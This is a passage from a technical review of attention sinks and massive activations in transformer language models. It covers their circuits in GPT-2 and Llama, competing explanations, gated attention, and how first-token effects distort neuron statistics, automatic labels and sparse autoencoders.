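A constant key attracts attention only if the queries of other tokens point toward it. The attention score depends on the dot product of the query and the key, which equals their lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. In Llama 3 8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key is shorter than other keys, which by itself would lower its score. But its cosine with other tokens' queries is so large that its score is still much higher than those of other keys.

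Suppose a head has 64 dimensions, so scores are divided by 8, and every query has length 20. Ordinary keys also have length 20 and a cosine of 0.1 with the query, which gives a score of 20 × 20 × 0.1 / 8 = 5. The sink's key has length 8 and a cosine of 0.7, which gives 14. After the softmax, this difference of 9 makes the sink's attention weight e⁹, or about 8,100, times that of an ordinary token. Even with 1,000 ordinary tokens, the sink gets 89 percent of the head's attention.

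Gu and colleagues measured the cosines in Llama 3 8B after rotary encoding, so the alignment evidently survives the rotation.

Not all heads use the constant key. Shangwen Sun and colleagues plotted the queries and keys of a sink head and a head without a sink in two dimensions. In the sink head, the queries lay closer to the spike tokens' keys than to ordinary keys, while in the other head they were about equally far from both. Such plots can distort distances, so Gu and colleagues' cosines are better evidence.

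The neurons in the step-up layer therefore affect attention indirectly. They give a token a vector that is easy to recognize, and each later head's query and key matrices determine how much attention that vector receives.

### A different circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 has position vectors and a learned bias in every query and key. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) shows that the position vectors and the query bias both help produce the attention sink in the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and 12 layers.

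Let uᵢ be the part of token i's query that depends on the token and b the query bias. Let tⱼ be the part of token j's key that depends on the token and c the key bias. Before the division by the square root of the head's dimension, the attention score is

(uᵢ + b)·(tⱼ + c) = uᵢ·tⱼ + b·tⱼ + uᵢ·c + b·c

The last two terms are the same for every j, so they cancel in the softmax. The second term, b·tⱼ, depends only on the token that receives attention. If it is large for one token, all later tokens attend more to that token, whatever they are. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that in most deeper layers, b·tⱼ is far larger for the first token than for any other.

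They trace this to the first MLP layer. Let p₁ be the first position vector and MLP(p₁) the output of the first MLP layer when p₁ is its only input. Then p₁ + MLP(p₁) approximates what the first position contributes to the residual stream after that layer. Although this approximation ignores attention and normalization, its cosine similarity with the signal that the position vector actually adds through the MLP is above 0.99 at the first position. Once attention and normalization are included, the median is still 0.76.

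The sum has massive values in channels 138, 378 and 447, each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. In later layers, the query bias and key matrix together give these channels unusually large weights, which makes b·t₁ large.

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the circuit by changing parts of the model while it processed 300 texts of 40 tokens each, taken from film reviews, mathematics problems and computer code. They measured the attention from tokens in the second half of each text to the first token, averaged over all heads in layers 4 to 11.

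| Change | Attention to first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Give the first token the second position vector | 0.017 |
| Swap the MLP-processed position signals of tokens 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap the raw position signals of tokens 1 and 2 | 0.557 |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero, keeping its position vector | 0.561 |
| Skip all MLP layers | 0.283 |
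| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
| Zero the key weights for the three massive channels | 0.367 |
| Zero the key weights for three random channels | 0.563 |

If attention were even, tokens 21 to 40 would give the first token 0.034 of their attention on average. Swapping the processed signals therefore removes the first token's advantage entirely. Without MLP layers, the first token still receives about eight times an even share, so the MLP layers are important but not the only cause. Skipping every MLP layer also damages the model in many other ways, so that result is hard to interpret.

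In an earlier experiment, Gu and colleagues moved the sink in GPT-2 XL by exchanging raw position vectors at the input, so the first MLP layer processed the exchanged vectors. Ran-Milo and colleagues made both of their swaps in the output of that layer, which explains why their results seem to conflict with the earlier one. For the raw swap, they took the part of the output that points along p₁ and turned it to point along p₂. This changes almost nothing if the output has little in that direction. The result shows that later layers don't rely on the raw direction in the MLP's output, but the model still needs the raw vector as input. The test with the second position vector confirms this.

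GPT-2's early neurons therefore do something useful with position vectors, although Gurnee and colleagues were surprised that the model has position neurons at all. Ran-Milo and colleagues analyzed the first MLP layer as a whole, so it is still unknown which neurons write the three massive channels.

Each part of this circuit is missing from at least one model that still has sinks. Llama models lack query biases, and other researchers have found sinks in some transformers without MLP layers and in others without position encoding. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures produce sinks through different circuits, so a fix that works on one model may fail on another.

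The circuits in GPT-2 and Llama still have a lot in common. In both, an early MLP layer writes extreme values into a few channels, and later heads read those channels through their keys. A model without a query bias can also easily imitate one because, as Ran-Milo and colleagues note, the query matrix can turn a residual stream component that is the same for every token into a constant part of every query. The circuits differ most clearly in what triggers the MLP layer, which is a position vector in GPT-2 and a token's attention to itself in Llama.

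### Neurons that turn heads down

A sink at the first token also lets other neurons control how much a head contributes. Gurnee and colleagues found such neurons in GPT-2 medium. These neurons act at the attending token, unlike the neurons behind massive activations, which act at the token that receives the attention.

In this model's median head, attending only to the begin token adds a vector 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. Suppose other tokens contribute vectors of length 1 and the begin token one of length 0.05, all in the same direction. With half of its attention on the begin token, the head adds a vector of length 0.53. With 95 percent, it adds one of length 0.10. Raising attention to the begin token therefore shrinks the head's output without changing how the remaining attention is divided among other tokens.

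A neuron can reduce an attention head's output by adding a vector to the residual stream that moves the head's query toward the begin token's key. To find candidate neurons, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output vector by a head's query matrix and took the dot product with the begin token's key. If the result is large and positive, the neuron should reduce the head's output, and if it is large and negative, the neuron should increase it.

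They tested the top candidate in layer 4, neuron 3594, on the first head of layer 5. At each token, they removed the neuron's contribution from the input of that head only. Where the neuron had been active, removing it reduced attention to the begin token and increased the head's output, as predicted. They show five more examples. These tests establish that the neurons can control heads, but not what information the neurons respond to or how much the model's predictions depend on them.

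Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 neurons in the same model that fire on the begin token, including most of the neurons with the longest weight vectors. They do not explain why there are so many. Plausibly, many neurons each contribute part of the begin token's vector, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### A way for a head to do nothing

The most common explanation for sinks is that the softmax makes attention weights sum to 1, so a head has to attend to something even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. The head can put that attention on a token whose value vector is close to zero, which adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

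The short output vectors in GPT-2 medium fit this explanation. Gu and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3 8B, where the first token's values are much shorter than those of other tokens. Barbero and colleagues describe a clear case in the first layer of Gemma 7B, where one head attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the begin token. The value vector is longest for the apostrophe and shortest for the begin token, so the head makes a large change after an apostrophe and very little change otherwise.

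Gu and colleagues tested this idea by giving models a separate place to put unneeded attention. They trained small Llama-style models, with about 60 million parameters, in which each head had one extra learned key. Its value vector was zero. If k* is the extra key, the head's output at token i becomes

[exp ℓ(i,1) v₁ + … + exp ℓ(i,i) vᵢ] / [exp(qᵢ·k*/√d) + exp ℓ(i,1) + … + exp ℓ(i,i)]

where d is the head's dimension here. The extra key appears only in the denominator, so attending to it shrinks the output. The results were clear:

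| Model | Sink at extra key | Sink at first token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Extra key, zero value | 73.3% | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Extra key with a learned value | 72.8% | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Extra value only | – | 17.5% | 3.73 |

When a model has an extra key, the first token is no longer a sink, and its massive activations disappear too. Gu and colleagues conclude that a sink works like a key bias that stores unneeded attention. The extreme output of the neurons in the step-up layer is therefore a way to build the equivalent of a key bias, which a designer could instead add to the model directly.

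The extra value vector has to be small for this to work. When Gu and colleagues fixed it at a vector of length 20 in a single coordinate, only 1.5 percent of heads had a sink at the extra key, and 25.9 percent had one at the first token again. If attending to the extra key adds a large vector, the head can no longer use that key to do nothing.

They also removed the requirement that attention weights sum to 1. In one set of models, they replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores. At 1 billion parameters, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45.1 to 2.5 percent, and the massive activations disappeared. The loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. In the small models, dividing the sigmoid weights by their sum brought sinks back in 30 percent of heads. This is strong evidence that sinks are useful because the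 weights must sum to 1, not because of the exponential function.

Rizwan and colleagues studied how the training objective affects attention to the first token. They trained models with about a million parameters to find a value hidden in a sequence of filler symbols. The first token received 31.6 percent of attention when the models were also trained to predict the next symbol at every position, and 4.9 percent when they were trained only on the final answer. Both kinds of model found the hidden value about equally often. In another test, the first token's share of attention rose from 9.5 to 43.8 percent when the randomized part of the filler increased from 15 to 50 percent.

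Both results fit the idea that heads use the sink when nothing in the text helps with the prediction. But the second result comes from a single training run per setting. In the first experiment, the three runs with predictions at every position gave 45.5, 8.9 and 40.5 percent, so chance plays a large role in models this small.

### A brake on mixing

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks keep the model from mixing information between tokens too much. After many layers of averaging by attention, the tokens' vectors can become so similar that the model can no longer tell them apart. A head that attends to the first token mixes in nothing from the rest of the text, because the first token never receives information from later ones.

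They derive an upper limit on how strongly a small change in token i can affect token j in the last layer. The limit is a sum over all routes from i to j through the layers, multiplied by a constant raised to the power of the number of layers. Each route contributes the product of the attention weights along it, with an extra weight for staying at the same token because of the residual connection. The derivation treats attention weights as fixed, although changing a token would also change them.

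A sink has such a large effect because attention weights multiply along a route. A route through two attention steps with weights of 0.5 contributes 0.25. If a sink takes 90 percent of the attention in both steps and the other weights shrink in proportion, they become 0.05 each and the route contributes 0.0025, so the influence of a distant token falls a hundredfold.

To test this, Barbero and colleagues replaced one word in a text, such as "greatest" with "best", and followed the effect through Gemma 7B. The change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors when they left out the begin token. The argument predicts this, but leaving out the begin token can also break a model in other ways. In small models they had trained with the begin token always first, leaving it out removed the sink and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Similar damage may explain some of the extra spread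 in Gemma.

The argument also predicts more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that give the begin token more than 80 percent of their attention does grow with size:

| Model | Layers | Heads | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.3% |

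But the prediction about size has mixed support. Gu and colleagues compared models of different sizes in five families and found a clear increase only in Pythia. They used the lower threshold of 0.3, which nearly all heads in some models already pass, so their measure could miss further increases in those models.

Barbero and colleagues trained models with about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Attention sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and became much more common as text length increased, before leveling off. All the models reached a similar loss.

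This explanation is compatible with the previous one, since a head that does nothing also mixes no information between tokens. They differ in why doing nothing is useful. The first concerns a single head with nothing relevant to attend to, while the second concerns the effect on the whole model when too many heads mix in too much information from other tokens. An experiment that only adds or removes sinks will rarely distinguish the two.

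### A bias toward nearby text

Shangwen Sun and colleagues propose that sinks help the model attend mainly to recent text. They observed that heads with sinks attend mostly to nearby tokens apart from the sink, and they tested the idea by training 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. For some models, the training loss counted only predictions with at least 1,024 or 2,048 tokens of earlier text.

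| Positions that count in training | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

They conclude that training on short contexts produces most sinks. When there is little earlier text, the most useful tokens are usually nearby, and a sink gives the model an easy way to reduce the influence of distant ones.

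They measured the sink ratio only on 64-token inputs, which weakens this conclusion. In the last four models, none of those 64 positions counted in training, so the models never had to make good predictions there. Heads might still use a sink at position 3,000, where the predictions did count. The enormous activations in three of these models suggest that the first token still has a special role. Rizwan and colleagues' experiment fits this reading, because the sink also shrank there when most positions stopped counting, even though the distance to the useful text stayed the same. Measuring the sink ratio at later positions would settle whether heads still use a sink there.

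The sink ratio in the top three rows hardly changes between 256 and 4,096 tokens. This may still be consistent with Barbero and colleagues, who found that the effect levels off and whose models without sinks were trained on contexts of only 128 tokens. Larger models with 20 times as much training data could plausibly reach that plateau by 256 tokens.

A sink also cannot make a head prefer nearby tokens over distant ones. The ratio of the head's attention to tokens j and k is

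a(i,j)/a(i,k) = exp(ℓ(i,j) − ℓ(i,k))

and the sink's score does not appear in it. A sink reduces all the other weights by the same factor. It can favor nearby text only by turning down some heads more than others, so that heads that read nearby text contribute more to the total. That makes this account a special case of the idea that a sink lets a head do nothing, with a claim about which heads benefit.

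### Sinks without massive activations

If sinks are useful, training might produce them even in models that cannot easily form massive activations. Shangwen Sun and colleagues tested this with three other forms of normalization in the same 7-billion-parameter design. Sandwich normalization normalizes each layer's output as well as its input, as Gemma 2 does. A variant of it normalizes the attention layer's input only for the queries and keys. DynamicTanh replaces RMSNorm with a function that limits each channel separately, so a large value in one channel does not shrink the others.

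| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (pre-norm) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, queries and keys only | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The sandwich design cuts the largest activation to about a seventh but barely changes the sink ratio. The DynamicTanh result is stronger evidence, because massive activations in that model could not produce the sparse, nearly constant vector that standard models use. The model still has the most sinks of the four, and its first token still attracts the attention. Massive activations can therefore produce sinks but are not necessary for them.

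Other training settings also move the largest activation and the sink ratio in opposite directions. Without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275, but the sink ratio fell from 46.0 to 33.8 percent. When Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained on 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, the largest activation fell to 1,848 and the sink ratio rose to 63.3 percent. Once the spike channels dominate a token's vector, making them larger hardly changes the normalized vector, so the sink ratio need not rise with the largest activation.

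The size of a head matters more. Reducing each head from 128 dimensions to 8 lowered the sink ratio from 46.0 to 4.1 percent, but the models with smaller heads were also worse overall, with a perplexity of 11.3. A fairer comparison varies the number of heads to keep the total number of dimensions constant. The sink ratio was then 11.0 percent with 512 heads of 8 dimensions and 52.1 percent with 16 heads of 256. This supports the geometric explanation of sinks, since a larger space makes it easier to keep the sink's key apart from all the others.

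Each of these comparisons gives one number per design. Sinks can vary greatly between training runs, at least in Rizwan and colleagues' tiny models, so small differences such as 46.0 against 44.7 percent mean little.

Gu and colleagues report a related result for small models that normalize the residual stream itself, as Vaswani and colleagues' model did. These models still had sinks in 13.5 percent of heads, compared with 18.2 percent in models with the standard arrangement. Massive values appeared just before each normalization, which then removed them from the stream.

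### Gated attention

If a head uses the sink to do nothing, a model with a direct way to switch heads off should not need one. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added such a switch. Let yᵢ be a head's output at token i and xᵢ the vector that the attention layer reads there. The gated output is

sigmoid(W xᵢ) ⊙ yᵢ

where W is a learned matrix. The sigmoid gives a number between 0 and 1 for each channel of the head's output, so the head can pass on everything, nothing or anything in between. They trained models on 3.5 trillion tokens and found no attention sinks in the gated versions.

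Rizwan and colleagues summarize measurements from a model with 15 billion parameters. Without a gate, the first token received 46.7 percent of attention on average, and 83 percent in one layer. With a gate, the average fell to 4.8 percent, and the average largest activation fell from about 1,053 to 94. The gates were nearly closed most of the time, with a mean value of 0.116. The gated model also performed better on texts longer than those it had trained on, scoring 58.8 on a test of long-text skills at 128,000 tokens, compared with 31.7 for the standard model.

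Shangwen Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment in their 7-billion-parameter models and varied what the gate depends on:

| Gate | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Depends on the current vector, one per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Depends on the current vector, one per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Depends on the current vector, one for all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
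| Fixed after training, one per channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Depends only on position | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Depends only on the token's embedding | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

A gate removes sinks only if it can respond to the context and treat heads separately, as one would expect if sinks let individual heads switch off depending on the text. A gate that depends only on position does not replace sinks, so their use varies from one token to the next, even though they usually form at a fixed position. A single gate shared by all heads removes most of the massive activation but leaves many sinks in place, another sign that the two do not always occur together.

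Models with a gate predict text equally well without sinks, which is hard to reconcile with Ran-Milo and colleagues' suggestion that sinks reflect a computational necessity. Transformers in general may well need to switch heads off, but a sink is only one way to do that. The gating results do not show whether the benefit of switching heads off comes from ignoring irrelevant text or from limiting the mixing of tokens, because a closed gate does both.

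In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) analyze how the gate acts on the part of a head's output that comes from sinks. When all tokens attend to the same sink, they all receive a similar vector. This shared pattern shows up as a dominant direction across the outputs at different tokens. Kim et al. prove that a gate can only weaken such a pattern, by an amount that depends on how far the gate closes at the tokens and channels involved.

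Kim, Shin and Park then measured the effect in a gated Qwen model with about a billion parameters. The gate kept 4.7 percent of the energy in patterns closely aligned with the most-attended tokens and 4.4 percent in other patterns, so it mostly shrinks everything equally. A difference appeared only after they put all channels on the same scale, when the aligned patterns kept 74.0 percent of their strength and the others 94.5 percent. These numbers support their argument that gating does more than shrink the output, but the selective effect is modest. Their method always labels at least one token per layer as a sink, because it selects tokens that receive at least half as much attention as the most-attended one. In a model with almost no sinks, some of those tokens may be ordinary.

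Some large models in regular use, including Qwen3-Next, have gated attention. It is less certain whether gated attention removes sinks at the largest model sizes and text lengths. Rizwan and colleagues point out that the published measurements stop at 15 billion parameters and 128,000 tokens. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and accepts a million tokens. It uses gated attention in 24 of its 93 layers and a mechanism without a softmax in the other 69, but its technical report gives only benchmark scores, with no measurements of sinks.

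Their own experiment with a gate was inconclusive. In their million-parameter models, the gate lowered the first token's share of attention from 31.6 to 26.1 percent, a drop much smaller than the variation between training runs. The gates had a mean value of 0.686 after a short training run, so they were mostly open and the heads had little chance to switch off. Evidently, a gate removes sinks only after the model has learned to close it.

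## How position distorts the measurements used to describe neurons

Researchers usually describe a neuron by running the model on a large collection of text, pooling the neuron's activations over all tokens, and computing averages, correlations or a list of the strongest examples. If the neuron behaves very differently at one position, that position can determine the result even when it makes up less than 1 percent of the tokens.

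The problem also affects neurons that are not specialized for the first token. Shangwen Sun and colleagues showed that, after the step-up layer, normalization turns a spike token into nearly the same vector in every text. Every neuron in a later layer that takes this vector as input therefore has an almost fixed activation on that token, which can be far from the neuron's usual values.

### Variance and correlation

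Suppose two neurons have nothing to do with each other. In passages of 128 tokens, both have an activation of 100 at the first token. At the other 127 tokens, their activations are independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Each neuron's mean is then 100/128 = 0.78, and its variance is

(1/128)(127/128) × 100² + (127/128) × 1 = 77.5 + 1.0 = 78.5

The first term, which comes from the difference between the first token and the rest, makes up 99 percent of the variance. It is also the covariance of the two neurons, because they are uncorrelated on the other tokens. Their correlation is therefore 77.5/78.5 = 0.99, but it drops to 0 when the first token is excluded.

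If the first-token activation is m, the noise variance s² and the passage length L, the correlation is

m² / (m² + L × s²)

The same two neurons have a correlation of 0.91 on passages of 1,024 tokens and 0.83 on passages of 2,048 tokens. A published correlation is therefore hard to interpret without the passage length.

The first token can also hide a real similarity. Suppose a third neuron does not respond to the first token but has a correlation of 0.9 with one of the other two at ordinary tokens. Over all tokens, their correlation is only 0.10, because the first-token activation raises the standard deviation of the neuron that responds to it from 1 to 8.9.

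In their search for neurons that recur across GPT-2 models, Gurnee and colleagues compared each correlation between neurons with the highest one they could get from random mixtures of neurons. This baseline offers some protection against correlations caused by position. It rises when many neurons in a layer respond strongly to the first token, because the mixtures then do too, but it rises much less when only a few neurons respond this way.

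Gurnee and colleagues also measured skew and kurtosis, which show how lopsided a distribution is and how extreme its outliers are. Recurring neurons scored high on both, as the researchers would expect of neurons that respond to one specific feature of the text. But the neurons in the example don't respond to the text at all, and they have a skew of 11 and a kurtosis of 123, compared with 0 and 3 for pure noise.

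Passage length has the predicted effect in real models. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured how much of the residual stream's variance lies along its first principal component, the direction in which the vectors vary most. In Pythia 160M, this share was 87.6 percent with passages of 128 tokens, 66.6 percent with 512 and 33.0 percent with 2,049. According to the formula, the ratio of this variance to the rest should fall fourfold each time the length quadruples. It fell 3.5-fold and then 4.0-fold, which is consistent with each passage containing about the same number of extreme tokens regardless of length.

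### Lists of the strongest examples

In the example, each neuron's strongest activations are all at first tokens, such as "The", "In" or "Yesterday". No text comes before these tokens, and later text can't affect the activation. These activations therefore have no text in common that could explain why the neuron fires.

In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) describe a current tool for building such lists. They ran the OLMo-7B model on 45,734 texts of up to 1,024 tokens, each starting with the same special token. That token attends only to itself, so each neuron has the same activation there in every text. Unless the search skips this token, a neuron that responds most strongly to it has 45,734 tied examples for the 16 places in the list. The tool cuts each example off two tokens after the strongest activation, so readers would see only the special token and the first two tokens of 16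 arbitrary texts.

A longer list would not help, because each text appears only once per list. If a neuron responds most strongly to a text's first token and more weakly to a later word, the text is listed only for the first token. However, GLUScope makes separate lists for the four combinations of signs that a gated neuron's two dot products can have, so the response to the later word is visible if its signs differ from those at the first token.

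### Automatic labels

Labeling systems usually give a language model the examples that activate a neuron most strongly and have it write a short description. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes two ways of presenting the examples. The first, which the website Neuronpedia uses, shows each token with its activation on a scale from 0 to 10. If a neuron has an activation of 100 at the first token and 4 on weather words, the weather words get 0.4, which rounds to zero. The second draws 15 examples at random from the 1,000 strongest. This adds variety for most neurons, but for this neuron all 15 would still be first tokens if the collection has more than 1,000 passages.

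The instructions are also based on the assumption that the text's content explains why a neuron fires. *ADAG* (2026) and *NeuronScope* (2026) use nearly the same prompt to ask for the features of text excerpts that make the neuron fire, without mentioning token positions. *DLM-Scope* (2026) uses a second model to check the label by predicting which examples activate the neuron, on the assumption that the neuron fires on a particular word, part of a word or concept. This check requires examples in which the neuron doesn't fire, but a first-token neuron fires in every example if they are all complete passages. If the examples come from the middle of passages, the first token is missing and the neuron never fires.

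Neuronpedia has an example of a mistaken label. It belongs to a feature of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, not a neuron, but the labeling method is the same. The automatically generated label is "references to legal or structured standards and their implications". When a user had eight other language models label the feature, all eight described the beginning of a text or sentence. So a better labeling model can solve part of the problem, at least when a visible begin token marks the start.

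Even the eight better labels describe only where the feature is strongest, which is a small part of what it does. The page shows that the feature is active on 34.9 percent of tokens. In passages of 128 tokens, begin tokens make up 0.8 percent of all tokens, so they can account for at most about 2 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active.

Delisle and Tan tested whether removing the dominant direction improves feature labels. They trained autoencoders on activations without the first principal component and added that component back afterward. They then measured how well the labels of the 100 most important features predicted when those features would fire, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Pythia 1.4B, the score rose from 0.55 to 0.73 when one model wrote the labels and another scored them, and from 0.67 to 0.74 when the two models swapped roles. Scores also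 rose in GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 7B but fell in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

### Leaving out the first token

The simplest remedy is to ignore the first token. Voita and colleagues did this when they looked for neurons in OPT that detect particular tokens. They counted a neuron if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95 percent of its firings and nearly always made it fire. They left out the begin token because it caused most of the firings of many neurons, which could otherwise have passed the test on that token alone.

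Developers of sparse autoencoders do much the same. Autoencoders are trained to minimize squared error, so a few very large vectors can dominate training just as they dominate a variance. *Gemma Scope* (2024) excludes begin, end and padding tokens when collecting activations. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, largely keep this training method and also exclude special tokens when they measure reconstruction error and how often features fire. Their evaluation passages are 1,024 tokens long.

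*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) instead drops activations with extremely large norms, which in its smaller models are most common at the first token of an input, but it does not give a cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median. Each removed about 0.8 percent of activations in the early and middle layers they tested, or about one token per 128-token passage.

Whether it is enough to leave out the first position depends on the model. Delisle and Tan computed the first principal component's share of the variance with and without it:

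| Model | All tokens | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no begin token | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In the last three rows, later tokens must also have extreme values. The result can also depend on how "first" is defined. In Gemma 2 2B, leaving out position zero lowered the share only from 76.5 to 66.7 percent, but leaving out all special tokens lowered it to 14.9 percent, evidently because the begin token was not at position zero in many passages.

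### What exclusion hides

A neuron that fires only at the first token looks dead when researchers exclude that token. One automatic evaluation on Neuronpedia uses 2 million tokens in passages of 128 and a threshold of 15 for calling a feature dead. Under these settings, a feature that fires only at the first token would fire 15,625 times if the count includes first tokens and never if it excludes them. A count that excludes them would also miss the neurons that write massive activations, on which many models depend heavily.

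A neuron that also responds to text would not look dead, but its description would be incomplete. In the two-neuron example, leaving out the first token gives the correct correlation of 0 but removes the only regular behavior either neuron has.

Excluding tokens from training also causes a problem if the autoencoder is later used on them. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders for GPT-2 with and without the vectors more than ten times the median length. On ordinary tokens, the filtered version was slightly better, leaving 9.3 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 9.4 percent for the standard version. Over all tokens, the filtered version's squared error was 3.5 times the total variance, while the standard version's was 0.4 percent of it. When the autoencoder's output replaced GPT-2's activations, the loss was 5.32 with the filtered version and 4.11 with the standard one.

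The mislabeled Gemma feature described above comes from *Gemma Scope*, whose autoencoders were trained without begin tokens. The feature activates most strongly on these tokens, so its strongest activations may reveal little about what it represents.

Other methods keep the extreme tokens but reduce their weight. *ScopeSAE* (2026) divides each token's squared error by the squared length of its vector, so a 10 percent error counts the same at a spike token as anywhere else. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that vector length causes problems well beyond the first token. It classifies 13.4 percent of the 64,450 active features in a standard autoencoder as encoding a direction, while most of the rest respond to length. Among features that appeared only in the standard autoencoder, 86 percent of activations fell on the longest quarter of vectors.

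### Separating position from text

Computing statistics separately for each position is better than leaving positions out. Voita and colleagues did this for firing rates, and Gurnee and colleagues plotted the mean and spread of position neurons at each position. A neuron's total variance is the variance of its position means plus the average variance within positions. In the example, the two terms are 77.5 and 1.0, so position accounts for 99 percent of the variance. Unlike the mutual-information score described earlier, this percentage doesn't require a definition of firing, so it also works for gated neurons.

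Computing the correlation separately at each position would show that the two neurons are unrelated. At the first token, neither neuron varies, so the correlation is undefined, and at every other position it is close to 0. This leaves fewer values for each correlation, but usually enough. Five million tokens split into 2,048-token passages give about 2,400 values per position, so chance correlations are typically around 0.02.

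Statistics computed at each position can't separate the effect of position from the effect of text that usually occurs there, such as titles and dates at the start of documents. They can also miss a neuron that fires on the first full stop, because that full stop's position differs from one passage to the next.

Changing the input can separate these possibilities. The table shows what should happen if a neuron responds to only one of four things:

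| Change | A particular word | The first position vector | Attention only to itself | The begin token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert other text after the begin token | Response moves with the word | Stays at the first token | Stays at the first token | Stays at the first token |
| Replace the begin token with an ordinary word | No change | Still fires at the first token | Still fires at the first token | Stops firing |
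| Give the first token another position vector | No change | Stops firing there | Still fires at the first token | Still fires at the first token |
| Fill the input with copies of one ordinary word | Every copy or none | First copy only | Every copy | No copy |

Inserting text before a word tests whether a neuron responds to the word itself or to its position in the passage. But the inserted text also changes what later tokens can attend to, so a weaker response may not be caused by position. Averaging over many different insertions of the same length reduces this problem.

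In models with position vectors, researchers can avoid this distortion by changing the position numbers and leaving the text alone. This doesn't work with rotary encoding, which represents position through the distances between tokens, because shifting every position number by the same amount leaves those distances unchanged.

Replacing or removing the begin token shows whether a neuron needs that particular token. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) ran several Gemma models on the sentence "Summer is warm. Winter is cold" with and without a begin token. Gemma 7B and two Gemma 2 models had massive activations only with the begin token, so being first in the sequence is not enough to produce them in these models. Gemma 3 models had them either way, but they were much smaller without the begin token. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that adding a begin token did not change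 where massive activations occurred in Llama 2, but moved some of them to the new token in Mixtral.

This test cannot separate the effect of being first from the effect of attending only to itself, because both are true of the first token. A run of repeated tokens can separate them in models without position vectors, as the experiments on Llama 2 showed. Trying several runs, each repeating a different word, is best, because a neuron that detects the repeated word would also fire on every copy.

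### Replacing activations instead of removing them

Ablation, which tests what a neuron does for the model, has the same weakness as the other measurements. Setting one of the example neurons to zero changes its activation by 100 at the first token and by about 1 elsewhere. Any damage probably comes from the change at the first token, but the overall loss does not show this.

Researchers often replace a neuron's activation with its mean instead of zero, because zero can be an unusual value for the model. The overall mean of 0.78 hardly helps in the example. At the first token, it is nearly as far from 100 as zero is, and at every other token, it is further from the usual value than zero is. Replacing each activation with the mean for its position keeps the 100 at the first token and removes only the variation between texts.

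Delisle and Tan compared the two kinds of mean for the first principal component of the residual stream. The table gives the model's loss:

| Model | Unchanged | Overall mean | Mean for each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 3.15 | 3.69 | 3.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 |

In GPT-2 and Llama, the position mean avoids almost all the damage, so these models depend on the usual value at each position but not on its variation between texts. These are also the two models in which leaving out the first position removed nearly all of the dominant variance. In Pythia and Qwen, extreme values also occur at later tokens. If the positions of these values vary from text to text, a position mean can't reproduce them, which would explain the remaining damage.

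Researchers can't use the position mean alone to find out what a constant activation does, because replacing the activation with that mean leaves it unchanged. They have to compare the mean with another replacement, as in the test that set massive activations either to zero or to their mean.

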